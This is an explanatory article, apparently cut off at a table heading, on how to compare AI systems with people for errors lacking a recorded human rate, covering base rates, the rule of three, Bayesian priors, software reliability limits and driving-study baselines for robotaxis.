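# Comparing AI systems with people on errors for which no human rate has been recorded

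## What is a human baseline, and why do some errors lack one?

A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's performance on the same task under comparable conditions. Much of machine learning relies on such comparisons. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes a convention by which researchers consider a problem solved once the best system, working alone, beats the human score. This works well enough when people fail often and someone has counted the failures, but it works badly for errors that people hardly seem to make.

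A driverless car drives past a school bus that has stopped to let children off. A lawyer files a brief, drafted with an AI tool, that cites a court case that does not exist. To tell whether these errors are as peculiar to machines as they seem, we would need to know how often human drivers pass stopped school buses and how often lawyers cited non-existent cases before they used AI tools.

### Rates, opportunities and error types

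Answering these questions requires a base rate, which is how often an error occurs per opportunity to make it. An opportunity is an occasion when a person or a system could have made the error, such as an encounter with a stopped school bus or a citation in a brief. Exposure is the total number of opportunities. Hardly anyone counts encounters with school buses, so "exposure" often refers to a stand-in, such as miles driven.

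An error type is a class of errors that share a description of what went wrong, regardless of who or what made them. "Passing a stopped school bus" is an error type. "AI hallucination" is a poor one, because it specifies that an AI made the error, so no person could commit it. The description also needs a standard of correctness that people accept, which can't be taken for granted. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) put questions from nine AI tests, most of them about social or moral judgement, to 117 people, who on average agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time.

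An error type lacks a human baseline when no usable human base rate exists for it. Sometimes nobody has run the study. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people who produced it. A team with a budget could fill such gaps. Baselines are harder to establish for errors in traffic, hospitals and law offices, because the human cases are scattered through ordinary life and are recorded only through certain channels.

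### Five reasons for a missing rate

The error may be truly rare. Airline pilots, for example, very rarely crash their aircraft on purpose. alyssavance (2022), replying to a reader of the LessWrong essay *Humans are very reliable agents*, cites a Wikipedia count of eight such cases on commercial flights in fifty years, out of about a billion flights. The low count is evidence of rarity because airliner crashes do not go unnoticed. But some of the eight cases are ambiguous, and reclassifying one would change the rate by an eighth.

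Other errors may happen constantly without being recorded. If a driver glances down, drifts into an empty lane and steers back, no police report or insurance claim follows. One reader of alyssavance's essay suspected that human drivers have many more lapses of this kind than an AI driver would, and fewer spectacular crashes. Death statistics cannot show whether this is true.

Other errors go unrecorded because somebody catches and repairs them first. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, mention copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and counting surgical instruments so that none is left inside the patient. If the count comes up one short and the nurse finds the missing clamp, the operation may well enter the statistics as uneventful. Another of alyssavance's readers recalled having read that pilots make about one error every six minutes and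 correct it. The comment gave no source, so the figure is worth little as a measurement, but it illustrates how much error a safe-looking record could contain.

An error can also be recorded under a different category. alyssavance compares about 500 accidental gun deaths a year in the United States with some 10 billion rounds of ammunition bought, or one death per 20 million rounds. The commenter gwern objected that guns look this safe only if one leaves out suicides and homicides. alyssavance replied that intentional killing is closer to a misaligned goal than to an error. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the rate depend on how officials classified each death.

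*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from questions meant to be easy for people, and it includes a case closer to the invented court ruling. One candidate question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty. When a chatbot gives a similar answer, users call it a hallucination. The reviewer who graded these answers attributed them to human rater error, so anyone searching the human data for "hallucination" would miss them.

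Lastly, errors may have been counted without a known number of opportunities to divide by. alyssavance estimated how often McDonald's workers yell racial slurs at customers, starting from about one news story a year, assuming that one incident in ten gets a story, and dividing by 70 million customers a day. The result is one incident per 2.5 billion customers. If only one incident in a thousand made the news, the rate would be a hundred times higher. It is also unclear whether each customer should count as an opportunity, since most visits contain nothing to set off an outburst.

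"People almost never do this" can seem true in each of these situations, because a casual search may turn up few human cases or none. If the error is truly rare, the statement is correct. If drivers make the error daily and steer back, or an editor strikes it out, or a clerk files it under a broader heading, the statement could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Until somebody establishes why so few cases turn up, the statement is itself an unmeasured claim. More than one reason may apply. For example, a driver who passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, and no agency logs all the buses that drivers meet.

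### What counts as one chance to err

Even with a good count of errors, the error rate can change greatly depending on what counts as an opportunity for error. In an essay, alyssavance argued that self-driving cars had lagged behind other uses of deep learning because researchers test models on average performance, while driving demands the reliability of people at their worst moments. The United States has around one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, people make 10 billion driving decisions for each fatal one. alyssavance compares this with a text-generating model from the AI safety group Redwood Research that was 99.997% reliable, or failed about once in 33,000 outputs. By this calculation, human drivers are about five orders of magnitude more reliable.

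A commenter, ArthurB, replied that drivers make many decisions but not 100 life-or-death ones per mile, and that a further decision can easily correct most of the bad ones. On that view, almost all of the 10 billion are moments when nobody could have died. The table shows how the human rate changes as the definition tightens. The numbers in its last two rows are illustrative, since nobody in the exchange proposed any.

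| What counts as an opportunity | Opportunities in 100 million miles | Deaths per opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Any decision, at 100 per mile | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any mile | 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| A life-or-death decision every 100 miles | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| A life-or-death decision every 3,000 miles | about 33,000 | about 1 in 33,000 |

In the bottom row, the human driver is exactly as reliable as the text model, even though the roads and deaths are the same. alyssavance called the numbers rough estimates but was confident that people would stay many orders of magnitude ahead under any method of calculation. That confidence looks misplaced, at least for this comparison, which also treats a traffic death and a bad sentence as comparable errors. The essay is more convincing when it makes the practical point that a test set of 10,000 images, a handful of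 them ambiguous, cannot reveal failures that occur once in a million.

In the same discussion, ArthurB pointed out that the figure includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, and that an attentive driver does far better. Another reader answered that the average, drunk drivers included, would be the right standard if robots replaced all drivers, but that a robotaxi replacing a taxi should be compared with taxi drivers. A third gave some of the credit for human reliability on the road to the engineers who designed the roads and cars. A baseline taken from traffic records therefore measures people together with the safety features built around them.

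A useful opportunity is an occasion on which the error could occur and which an observer can count in the same way for a person and a machine. In the school bus example, the opportunities are encounters with stopped school buses. Miles driven would not work, because a fleet that keeps to motorways can cover many miles without encountering a bus that is letting children off.

### What the guidance asks for

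Recent guidance on human baselines deals mostly with tests that researchers can give to recruited people. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, calls validated baselines beneficial and says they should be statistically robust. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, is more specific about what a report should include: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the human scores and their uncertainty, and any difference between the human test and the machine's. Citing earlier work by Wei and colleagues, it warns that small samples have often produced noisy baselines, and recommends power calculations to work out in advance how many people a study needs. If there is no human baseline,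 the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the AI system's tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, response format and tools. Researchers would then locate the system's performance in the distribution of human scores, for example above the median or at the 99th percentile.

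People and AI systems should be compared under equal conditions because human accuracy depends on how people are tested. Kang and colleagues showed people the same pictures and questions under four viewing conditions. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% when people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds to 81.0% when they knew the question and could look as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat people in the 80-millisecond condition, but only 6 beat people who had unlimited time.

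A percentile describes how many people a system outscores over a set of tasks. It gives almost no information about how often either the system or a person makes a particular rare error, and recruiting more participants helps less than one might hope. The large study by Kang and colleagues had 153 participants and 35,136 trials. If people made some error once in a million trials, the expected number of such errors in a study of that size would be 0.035. To expect one error, the study would need about 4,400 participants, each completing as many trials on average.

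Recruited people get bored, and their careless answers can hide a very rare error. In one part of their study, Kang and colleagues had to exclude one of 34 recruits for clicking through without attention. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) raises the possibility that errors in its human sample came from inattention or guessing, and also reports a check for whether some participants were really language models. If one answer in a thousand is careless, careless answers will outnumber a one-in-a-million error by a thousand to one. Even on the easy questions of Kelly and colleagues, single raters got 80.3% of the candidates right. They got 90.8% of the final test questions right, but that figure is inflated because the team had discarded every question that fewer than three of four people solved.

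### Whether machines err in a different way

Schneier and Sanders argue that weirdness, rather than frequency or severity, sets AI mistakes apart from human ones. In their account, human mistakes come at the edges of a person's knowledge, cluster together, and grow more likely with fatigue or distraction. People also tend to admit ignorance where they make mistakes, so someone who gets one calculus question wrong will often answer "I don't know" to the next. A language model's mistakes, they argue, are spread seemingly at random across all topics, and the model is as confident when wrong as when right. They grant that some of this oddity is more human than it looks, since people also change their answers when a pollster rephrases a question.

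Ying and colleagues call a system human-level if it matches people's accuracy, and human-like if it shows similar patterns of error and uncertainty. To test whether a system is human-like, researchers would give people and models the same items, with several related items for each person, and record confidence on both right and wrong answers. They have done parts of this, with mixed results.

Whether people and models have difficulty with the same items depends on the task. Kelly and colleagues found that the categories that were harder for people were, if anything, easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, while models did worst on tasks such as counting objects in a picture. But the team had chosen its questions because models failed them, which biases the comparison towards finding a difference. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning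 models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite for 160 problems about finding the best explanation. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, compared with 84.6% on problems that at least three quarters got right.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, and reconstructed the faulty rules behind about half of the wrong answers. The most common mistake for both people and models was to tie the rule to the wrong feature of the objects. Yet people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Their success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models. Evidently, people and models can differ in where they make errors without differing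 as much in the kinds of errors they make, and Schneier and Sanders do not separate these two differences in their claim.

Their point about confidence has more support. *CogBattery* (2026), which compared 54 open-weight models with published human data, found that the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. The probabilities that the models assigned internally did about as well as people's confidence. How much doubt models express also depends on their developer. Among the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, Anthropic's models hedged in 39%, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The team did not label hedging in correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether hedging was a useful warning of error.

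Kelly and colleagues' test also lacks a human baseline for how errors cluster. Each question has four closely related versions, and a model that failed one version was only slightly more likely to fail the others, much as Schneier and Sanders would predict. Errors were far from even across topics. Misread images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions included an image. The human raters answered only one version of each question, so the study did not measure whether a person who fails one version also fails the other three, as the calculus example assumes.

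## What can be concluded from an error nobody has seen a person make?

Suppose that auditors check 10,000 citations that lawyers wrote without AI tools and find that every cited case exists. They then check 20,000 citations from an AI drafting tool and find five invented cases. These numbers are made up, but comparisons of this kind typically involve a handful of machine errors and a human count of zero. The zero is evidence about how often lawyers invent cases, and its strength depends mostly on how many of their citations were checked. It doesn't show that lawyers never invent cases, or even that the tool is clearly worse.

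### The rule of three

Let p be the human base rate, here the probability that a lawyer's citation is an invention. The probability that one citation is sound is 1 − p, and the probability that n citations in a row are sound is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so that np ≈ 3 and

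p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 citations without the error, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3 in 10,000, or one in 3,333. The exact bound is one in 3,339. Any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The approximation is already good for small samples. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%.

*If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) made the rule well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can exclude only complication rates above about 5%.

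The 3 in 3/n comes from the choice of 95% confidence. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records in a database match a description, uses 90%, which gives 2.303/n. The figure would be 4.6/n at 99% and 0.69/n at 50%.

The figure of 3 in 10,000 is an upper bound on the lawyers' rate, not an estimate of it. It is higher than the tool's observed rate of 2.5 in 10,000, but that does not show that lawyers invent more cases than the tool does. The comparable figure for the tool is its own 95% upper bound, which is about 5.3 in 10,000.

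*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the estimate also becomes more pessimistic when people add several such bounds together. If the auditors checked the same 10,000 citations for ten kinds of error and found none, adding the ten bounds would give 30 in 10,000. But the bound on all ten kinds together is still 3 in 10,000, because the lawyers made no errors of any of those kinds. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance calls for the rule of three when a company assigns a frequency to a side effect that turned up only after the trials, which can similarly make some effects look more common than they are.

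### What the rule assumes

The derivation multiplies n probabilities together, which is valid only if the opportunities are independent. Citations are not independent, because each lawyer writes many of them. Suppose 100 lawyers wrote 100 citations each, and only a few lawyers have a habit of inventing cases. The sample then contains 100 independent observations of whether a lawyer has the habit. If one lawyer in fifty had it, there would still be a 13% chance of drawing 100 lawyers without it. The 95% upper bound on the share of such lawyers is about 3%, and if each of them invented one citation in ten, the overall rate could be 30 in 10,000, ten times what the simple rule allows. Software testers face the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work in which small departures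 from independence changed the conclusions considerably.

The rule also assumes a constant rate, but 3/n is still a valid bound on the average rate in the sample if the rate varies between citations, as long as the citations are independent. A clean record is then slightly less likely than the formula implies. The bound may not hold for citations written under other conditions. For example, ten thousand clean citations from unhurried appeal briefs put no limit on the rate among lawyers writing at two in the morning before a deadline.

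The third assumption is that the auditors would have noticed every invented case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who see a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If the auditors would have noticed only one invented case in ten, the upper bound is ten times higher.

A further problem arises when someone examines many error types and then picks out those with no human cases. If people make each of 100 kinds of error at a rate of 3 in 10,000, each kind has a 5% chance of not appearing in an audit of 10,000 cases, so about five of the 100 will have no recorded human cases by chance. Anyone compiling a list of errors that only machines make would probably include those five. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses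 this situation and calls for methods that account for the number of unseen outcomes.

### Zero errors against five

Whether the drafting tool is worse than the lawyers is a separate question from how high the lawyers' rate could be. Suppose that the two rates were equal. Each of the five invented cases would then be equally likely to fall on any of the 30,000 citations. Two thirds of those citations came from the tool, so all five would fall on the tool's side with probability

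(2/3)^5 = 0.13

If the rates were equal, chance would produce this result about one time in eight, so it does not rule out equal rates at the usual 5% level. The calculation also assumes that the five errors are independent. If all five came from a single bad brief, they would be closer to one event than to five, and the probability would be nearer to 2/3.

The same reasoning gives a range for r, the tool's rate divided by the lawyers' rate. The expected share of errors on the tool's side is 20,000r / (20,000r + 10,000), or 2r/(2r + 1). The probability that all five errors fall there is that share raised to the fifth power. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives a share of 0.549 and a ratio of about 0.61. With 95% confidence, the tool invents cases at least 0.61 times as often as lawyers do, so it may still invent them less often. The ratio has no upper limit, because the data are consistent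 with a lawyers' rate arbitrarily close to zero.

The ratio of the observed rates is undefined because the lawyers' rate is zero. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists alternatives that researchers use, including reporting only the difference between the rates or applying a continuity correction, which adds a small number to every count. The common choice is to add one half, which gives a ratio of 5.5 in this example, but adding one tenth would give 25.5. A ratio calculated this way therefore depends largely on the correction chosen. The difference is less sensitive to such choices. The tool's observed rate is 2.5 in 10,000 higher than the lawyers'.

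How many clean human citations would settle the matter? If m is that number, equality becomes untenable at the 5% level (one-sided) when

(20,000 / (20,000 + m))^5 = 0.05

which gives m of roughly 16,400. The lower limit on the ratio rises in proportion, so showing that the tool is at least ten times worse would take about 164,000 clean citations. The larger sample may also fail to stay clean. If lawyers in fact invent cases at a tenth of the tool's observed rate, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one invention turns up among 16,400 citations, and with one human error on the books the required number rises to about 27,800.

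More data on the tool would help little. Suppose auditors had checked enough of its citations to know that its error rate was exactly 2.5 in 10,000. Lawyers with the same rate would still have an 8% chance of producing 10,000 citations with no such error. Past a certain point, the human sample limits the comparison, and human cases are slow and expensive to collect, whereas a company can run its system as often as it likes.

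### Bayesian estimates from no errors

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate, but some decisions need a best estimate. Bayesian statistics provides one by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes about the rate before seeing the data, and updating it with the data to get a posterior. In a Poisson model, which suits rare events, the probability of no errors in n opportunities at rate λ is e^(−λn), so the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by e^(−λn).

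Two priors are common when people want to assume little. The flat prior gives every rate equal weight. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√λ, so it gives more weight to low rates. Its advantage is that the answer is the same whether one works with the rate or, say, its logarithm. The table applies both priors to the 10,000 clean citations. Its last column adds the tool's five errors in 20,000, using the same prior for the tool's rate.

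| Prior | Mean human rate | 95% upper bound | Chance that the next 10,000 are also clean | Probability that the tool's rate is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5/n, or 1 in 20,000 | 1.92/n, or 1 in 5,200 | 71% | 96% |
| Flat | 1/n, or 1 in 10,000 | 3/n, or 1 in 3,300 | 50% | 91% |

The flat prior reproduces the rule of three, and the Jeffreys prior halves the best guess. Given the same citations, someone who requires 95% probability before calling the tool worse would call it worse under only one of these priors.

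The prior has this much influence because a clean record rules out high rates but hardly distinguishes among low ones. A rate of one in 100,000 would produce 10,000 clean citations about 90% of the time, and a rate of one in a billion would do so almost always, so which of the two is judged more likely depends mostly on the prior. The choice of prior matters less when there are more errors. If the lawyers had made 100 errors, the two estimates would be 100.5/n and 101/n, which are nearly the same.

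Some priors meant to assume nothing about the failure rate don't work when no failures have been observed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a prior proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the failure rate. This is a reasonable way to let the estimate depend mainly on the data when there are some failures to count. With zero failures, the posterior has no finite total, so it gives no usable prediction.

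Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, concluded that analysts should build what they know into the prior instead of looking for a neutral one. For lawyers, they might include that courts sanction lawyers for misleading them and that opposing counsel look cases up. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed. An analyst who fills the gaps with a convenient curve adds assumptions that nobody has defended, and when there are no errors to count, those assumptions can determine the result.

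Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid this. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that the assessor states only the few beliefs he or she can justify. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one least favourable to the claim under test. A claim that holds under that prior also holds under every other prior that fits.

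In the citation example, suppose the assessor's only prior belief is that, with probability θ, lawyers invent at most one citation in 100,000. The claim is that they invent fewer than one in 4,000, the tool's observed rate, which the calculation treats as known. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly one in 100,000 and the rest on a rate just above one in 4,000, because a clean record is more likely there than at any other rate that makes the claim false. Ten thousand clean citations are about 11 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, so they multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 11. An assessor who starts at 50% ends at 92%, one who starts at 90% ends at 99%, and one who starts at 10% reaches only 55%. The conclusion still depends on prior belief, but that belief is now a single number that other people can see and dispute.

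Whether an assumption is conservative depends on the claim it supports. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives an example in which a seemingly pessimistic assumption leads to too much confidence. Suppose that an assessor thinks a program is either perfect or fails nearly every time. After a single success, the assessor is almost sure that the program is perfect. Winkler and his co-authors likewise hold that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and they warn that cautious bounds can cause trouble when used in a later calculation.

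When an AI system is compared with people, assuming a high human error rate "to be safe" favors the system, because it makes the human standard easier to beat. For a decision about whether to replace people, it seems better to report the full posterior distribution, along with a worst-case calculation for the specific claim.

### What it costs to test for rare failures

The rule of three can also be used in reverse, to find how many error-free trials would demonstrate a target rate. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), does this for self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, three times the average distance between deaths in human driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving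 day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A fleet of 2,000 cars at the same pace would cover the same distance in under eight months.

This test needs fewer miles than other tests of the death rate because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if that rate were the same as the human one. If the fleet's true rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles. More frequent events require far fewer miles. Showing that the fleet's rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing the same for reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without a crash.

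The blog Driverless Future objects that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The objection is sound, because the calculation assumes independent events and deaths in the same crash are not independent. But with the blog's figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, the change raises the required distance by only about 9%.

Zhao and colleagues reworked the 275 million miles with conservative Bayesian inference. They assumed that engineers had aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% confident before any road test that the engineers had succeeded would need only 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car was at least as safe as people. An assessor who began with 10% confidence would need 476 million. The lower figure is justified only if something supports the 90%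 confidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers could check thoroughly. Even then, no amount of driving without a death would justify claiming, from that belief alone, that the car is more than 100 times safer.

Kalra and Paddock point out that the human death rate, treated as known in all these figures, is uncertain. One year's deaths are only a sample of the underlying risk, and the rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Injuries and crashes are also under-recorded, with one estimate putting the unrecorded share at 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. Allowing for an uncertain human rate means testing two unknowns against each other, which takes still more miles. These problems arise even though road deaths are among the best-counted human errors. Where there is no human baseline, an analyst has no target to put into the formula and has to start by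 estimating the human rate.

### Very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini considered a requirement that a civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, they calculated, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They then examined what failure-free testing can show. Under a flat prior, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing, which is one half when t equals t₀. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years for one machine.

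Stronger prior belief in a system's reliability shortens the test needed, but Littlewood and Strigini showed how strong that belief must be. In their example, the system must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the testers can run it for only a thousand. One prior that meets the requirement after a test without failures already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test raised that chance by only about four percentage points.

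Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy for that long would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one expected failure. They also examined reliability growth models, which project how a program improves as engineers find and remove its bugs. One program was projected to need 23 bugs removed, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years because the rarest bugs take the longest to appear.

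One reply is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept this for systems that act seldom. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A flight computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so this method would save no time. Computers have since become far cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is sound and whether the program that marks the answers is right. They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They reply that the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

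Redundancy does not avoid the need to measure very small failure rates. If three teams each write a version of the program and the majority decides, the system fails only when two versions are wrong at once. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated that if each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, a system running once a second has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything up to about one in 100. Testing for independence would require measuring how often two versions fail together, which is also a tiny rate. Littlewood and Strigini give good reason to doubt that the versions would fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input was probably difficult and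 the next version is more likely to fail too. The same argument applies to a lawyer and the colleague who checks the citations.

Strigini and Povyakalo offer a more promising reply. Engineers can sometimes argue that a simple program contains no dangerous faults. If that argument has a 90% chance of being correct, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously, however long it runs. Operation without failure strengthens the case. Starting from only a 50% chance of perfection, one failure-free year gives at least an 80% chance of another, even under the least favourable prior. But the initial 90% or 50% still has to be justified, and past success supports such figures slowly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, if one starts out ignorant, a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, so after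 ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

Some practitioners would rather not use numerical estimates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites aviation guidance that declines to endorse methods for predicting software reliability because the available ones did not give trustworthy results. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini describe respected colleagues who consider such probabilities a temptation to self-delusion, and others who use the infeasibility argument to defend certification by good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any dispute over which practices work best is about which lead to fewer accidents, and is therefore about probabilities. This seems right, and even a weak bound shows how much is unknown, which a certificate of good practice does not.

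The same arithmetic applies to people. To show that they make an error less than once in a billion opportunities, someone would need to observe about three billion opportunities without a case. Inspection can't rule the error out either, because nobody can examine a lawyer and certify that he or she is incapable of inventing a citation. The evidence about people comes instead from the vast number of flights, briefs and journeys to work they have completed over decades, outside any test. A billion flights without a given error would put its rate below about three per billion flights, provided that somebody would have noticed the error.

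## What do recordings of ordinary driving reveal about human error?

The absence of recorded errors is evidence that people rarely make them only if somebody would have noticed, and on the road usually nobody would. Naturalistic driving studies use cameras and sensors to record volunteers' everyday driving continuously, so researchers can count errors that never reached the police or an insurer. The same equipment logs the miles driven, a measure of exposure that most error counts lack.

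### From video to a crash count

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) describes the first large study of this kind, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute carried out for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Researchers fitted 100 cars, 78 of them privately owned, with five video channels and motion sensors, and recorded each car for 12 to 13 months. Drivers received no special instructions, and no experimenter rode with them. The 241 drivers covered about two million miles and had 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents.

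The cars produced almost 43,000 hours of data, which one analyst working full time would need about 20 years to watch. Researchers therefore use software to pick out the moments worth watching. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in SHRP 2, the largest study of the kind, which recorded more than 3,500 participants at six US locations between 2010 and 2013. An algorithm searched the sensor data for signs of trouble, such as harsh acceleration, swerving or the activation of a safety system. Analysts then watched the video of each flagged moment and decided whether it showed a crash, a near-crash or neither. For each crash or near-crash, they recorded what the driver was doing, how the vehicles moved, and the road and weather conditions.

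Analysts labelled about 32,000 randomly chosen moments of driving in the same way, as a comparison group. Suppose half of the drivers who crashed had been looking at a phone. To tell whether this made a crash more likely, we would also need to know how often drivers look at their phones when nothing goes wrong.

The SHRP 2 analysts found about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes in 34.5 million miles of driving, or 58 crashes per million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) lists a rate of 20.2 per million miles, taken from an earlier analysis of the same study. The two analyses probably defined a crash differently. The 100-Car researchers' definition, for example, included any physical contact with a vehicle, object or pedestrian. It also included hitting a kerb at more than 35 mph, which is a driving error that few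 drivers would call a crash.

### Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco

Robotaxi companies needed a human baseline for dense city streets, which neither these studies nor national statistics provided. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), explains that the national mileage files lack the detail about location that the crash files have. An analyst can therefore count crashes on busy urban streets but can't calculate a crash rate, because the matching mileage is missing.

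Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes a study meant to fill this gap. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since stopped driverless operations, worked with General Motors and the Michigan and Virginia Tech institutes. Between 2016 and 2018 they recorded 5.6 million miles driven by ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, leaving out some faster roads. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) reports that the Michigan fleet had 1,149 vehicles and covered over five million miles. The Virginia Tech fleet had 89 vehicles with more precise instruments and covered about half a million miles.

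Some vehicles belonged to both fleets, so the researchers could estimate how many crashes both methods had missed. Suppose each method detects 20 crashes in the shared vehicles, including 10 that both detect. Each method has then detected half of the crashes the other found. If the two methods miss crashes independently, each detects about half of all crashes, and the true total is about 40. The study used a more elaborate Bayesian model, which gave one crash per 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million miles.

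Cruise then estimated, in its own analysis, how often ride-hail drivers had crashes with a "meaningful risk of injury". It counted crashes above a 5 mph cut-off and any that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. There were 66 of these, or one per 85,027 miles. The two fleets' methods had given different results for minor crashes but not for these, so this rate depends less on the statistical correction. But with only 66 crashes, chance alone would allow a rate anywhere from about one per 67,000 miles to one per 110,000.

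Chen and Shladover, of the University of California, Berkeley, raise two objections to the overall rate. First, the study may have counted some crashes twice, because records that did not match exactly across the two datasets may have described the same event. In the made-up example, failing to match two of the ten shared crashes would raise the estimated total from 40 to 50. Second, they found it unclear how the study decided which crashes had happened inside the city boundary. The study had a high-confidence rate for a small area but used a different, higher one for the whole city. Both problems would make human drivers look worse and robotaxis look better. Cruise also developed the model that combined the two fleets and used the result to judge its own cars.

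Chen and Shladover tried another baseline, using the San Francisco mileage and crashes that Uber had reported to a California regulator for 2020. Against this baseline, Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than human drivers, and those of its competitor Waymo crashed less often. Cruise had announced 65% fewer collisions than the human ride-hail drivers, so the choice of human baseline determined whether its cars looked better or worse than people. Both comparisons are flawed. Uber appears to have recorded a crash only after someone complained, so its records probably leave out many small contacts that a robotaxi company would have to report. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to show whether the driverless cars or the human drivers were safer.

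### How much the police never hear about

The table compares human crash rates based on recordings with those based on police reports. The rate for the 100-Car Study is its 82 crashes divided by two million miles. Kusano and colleagues list the other rates.

| Source of the human rate | Drivers and roads | Crashes per million miles |
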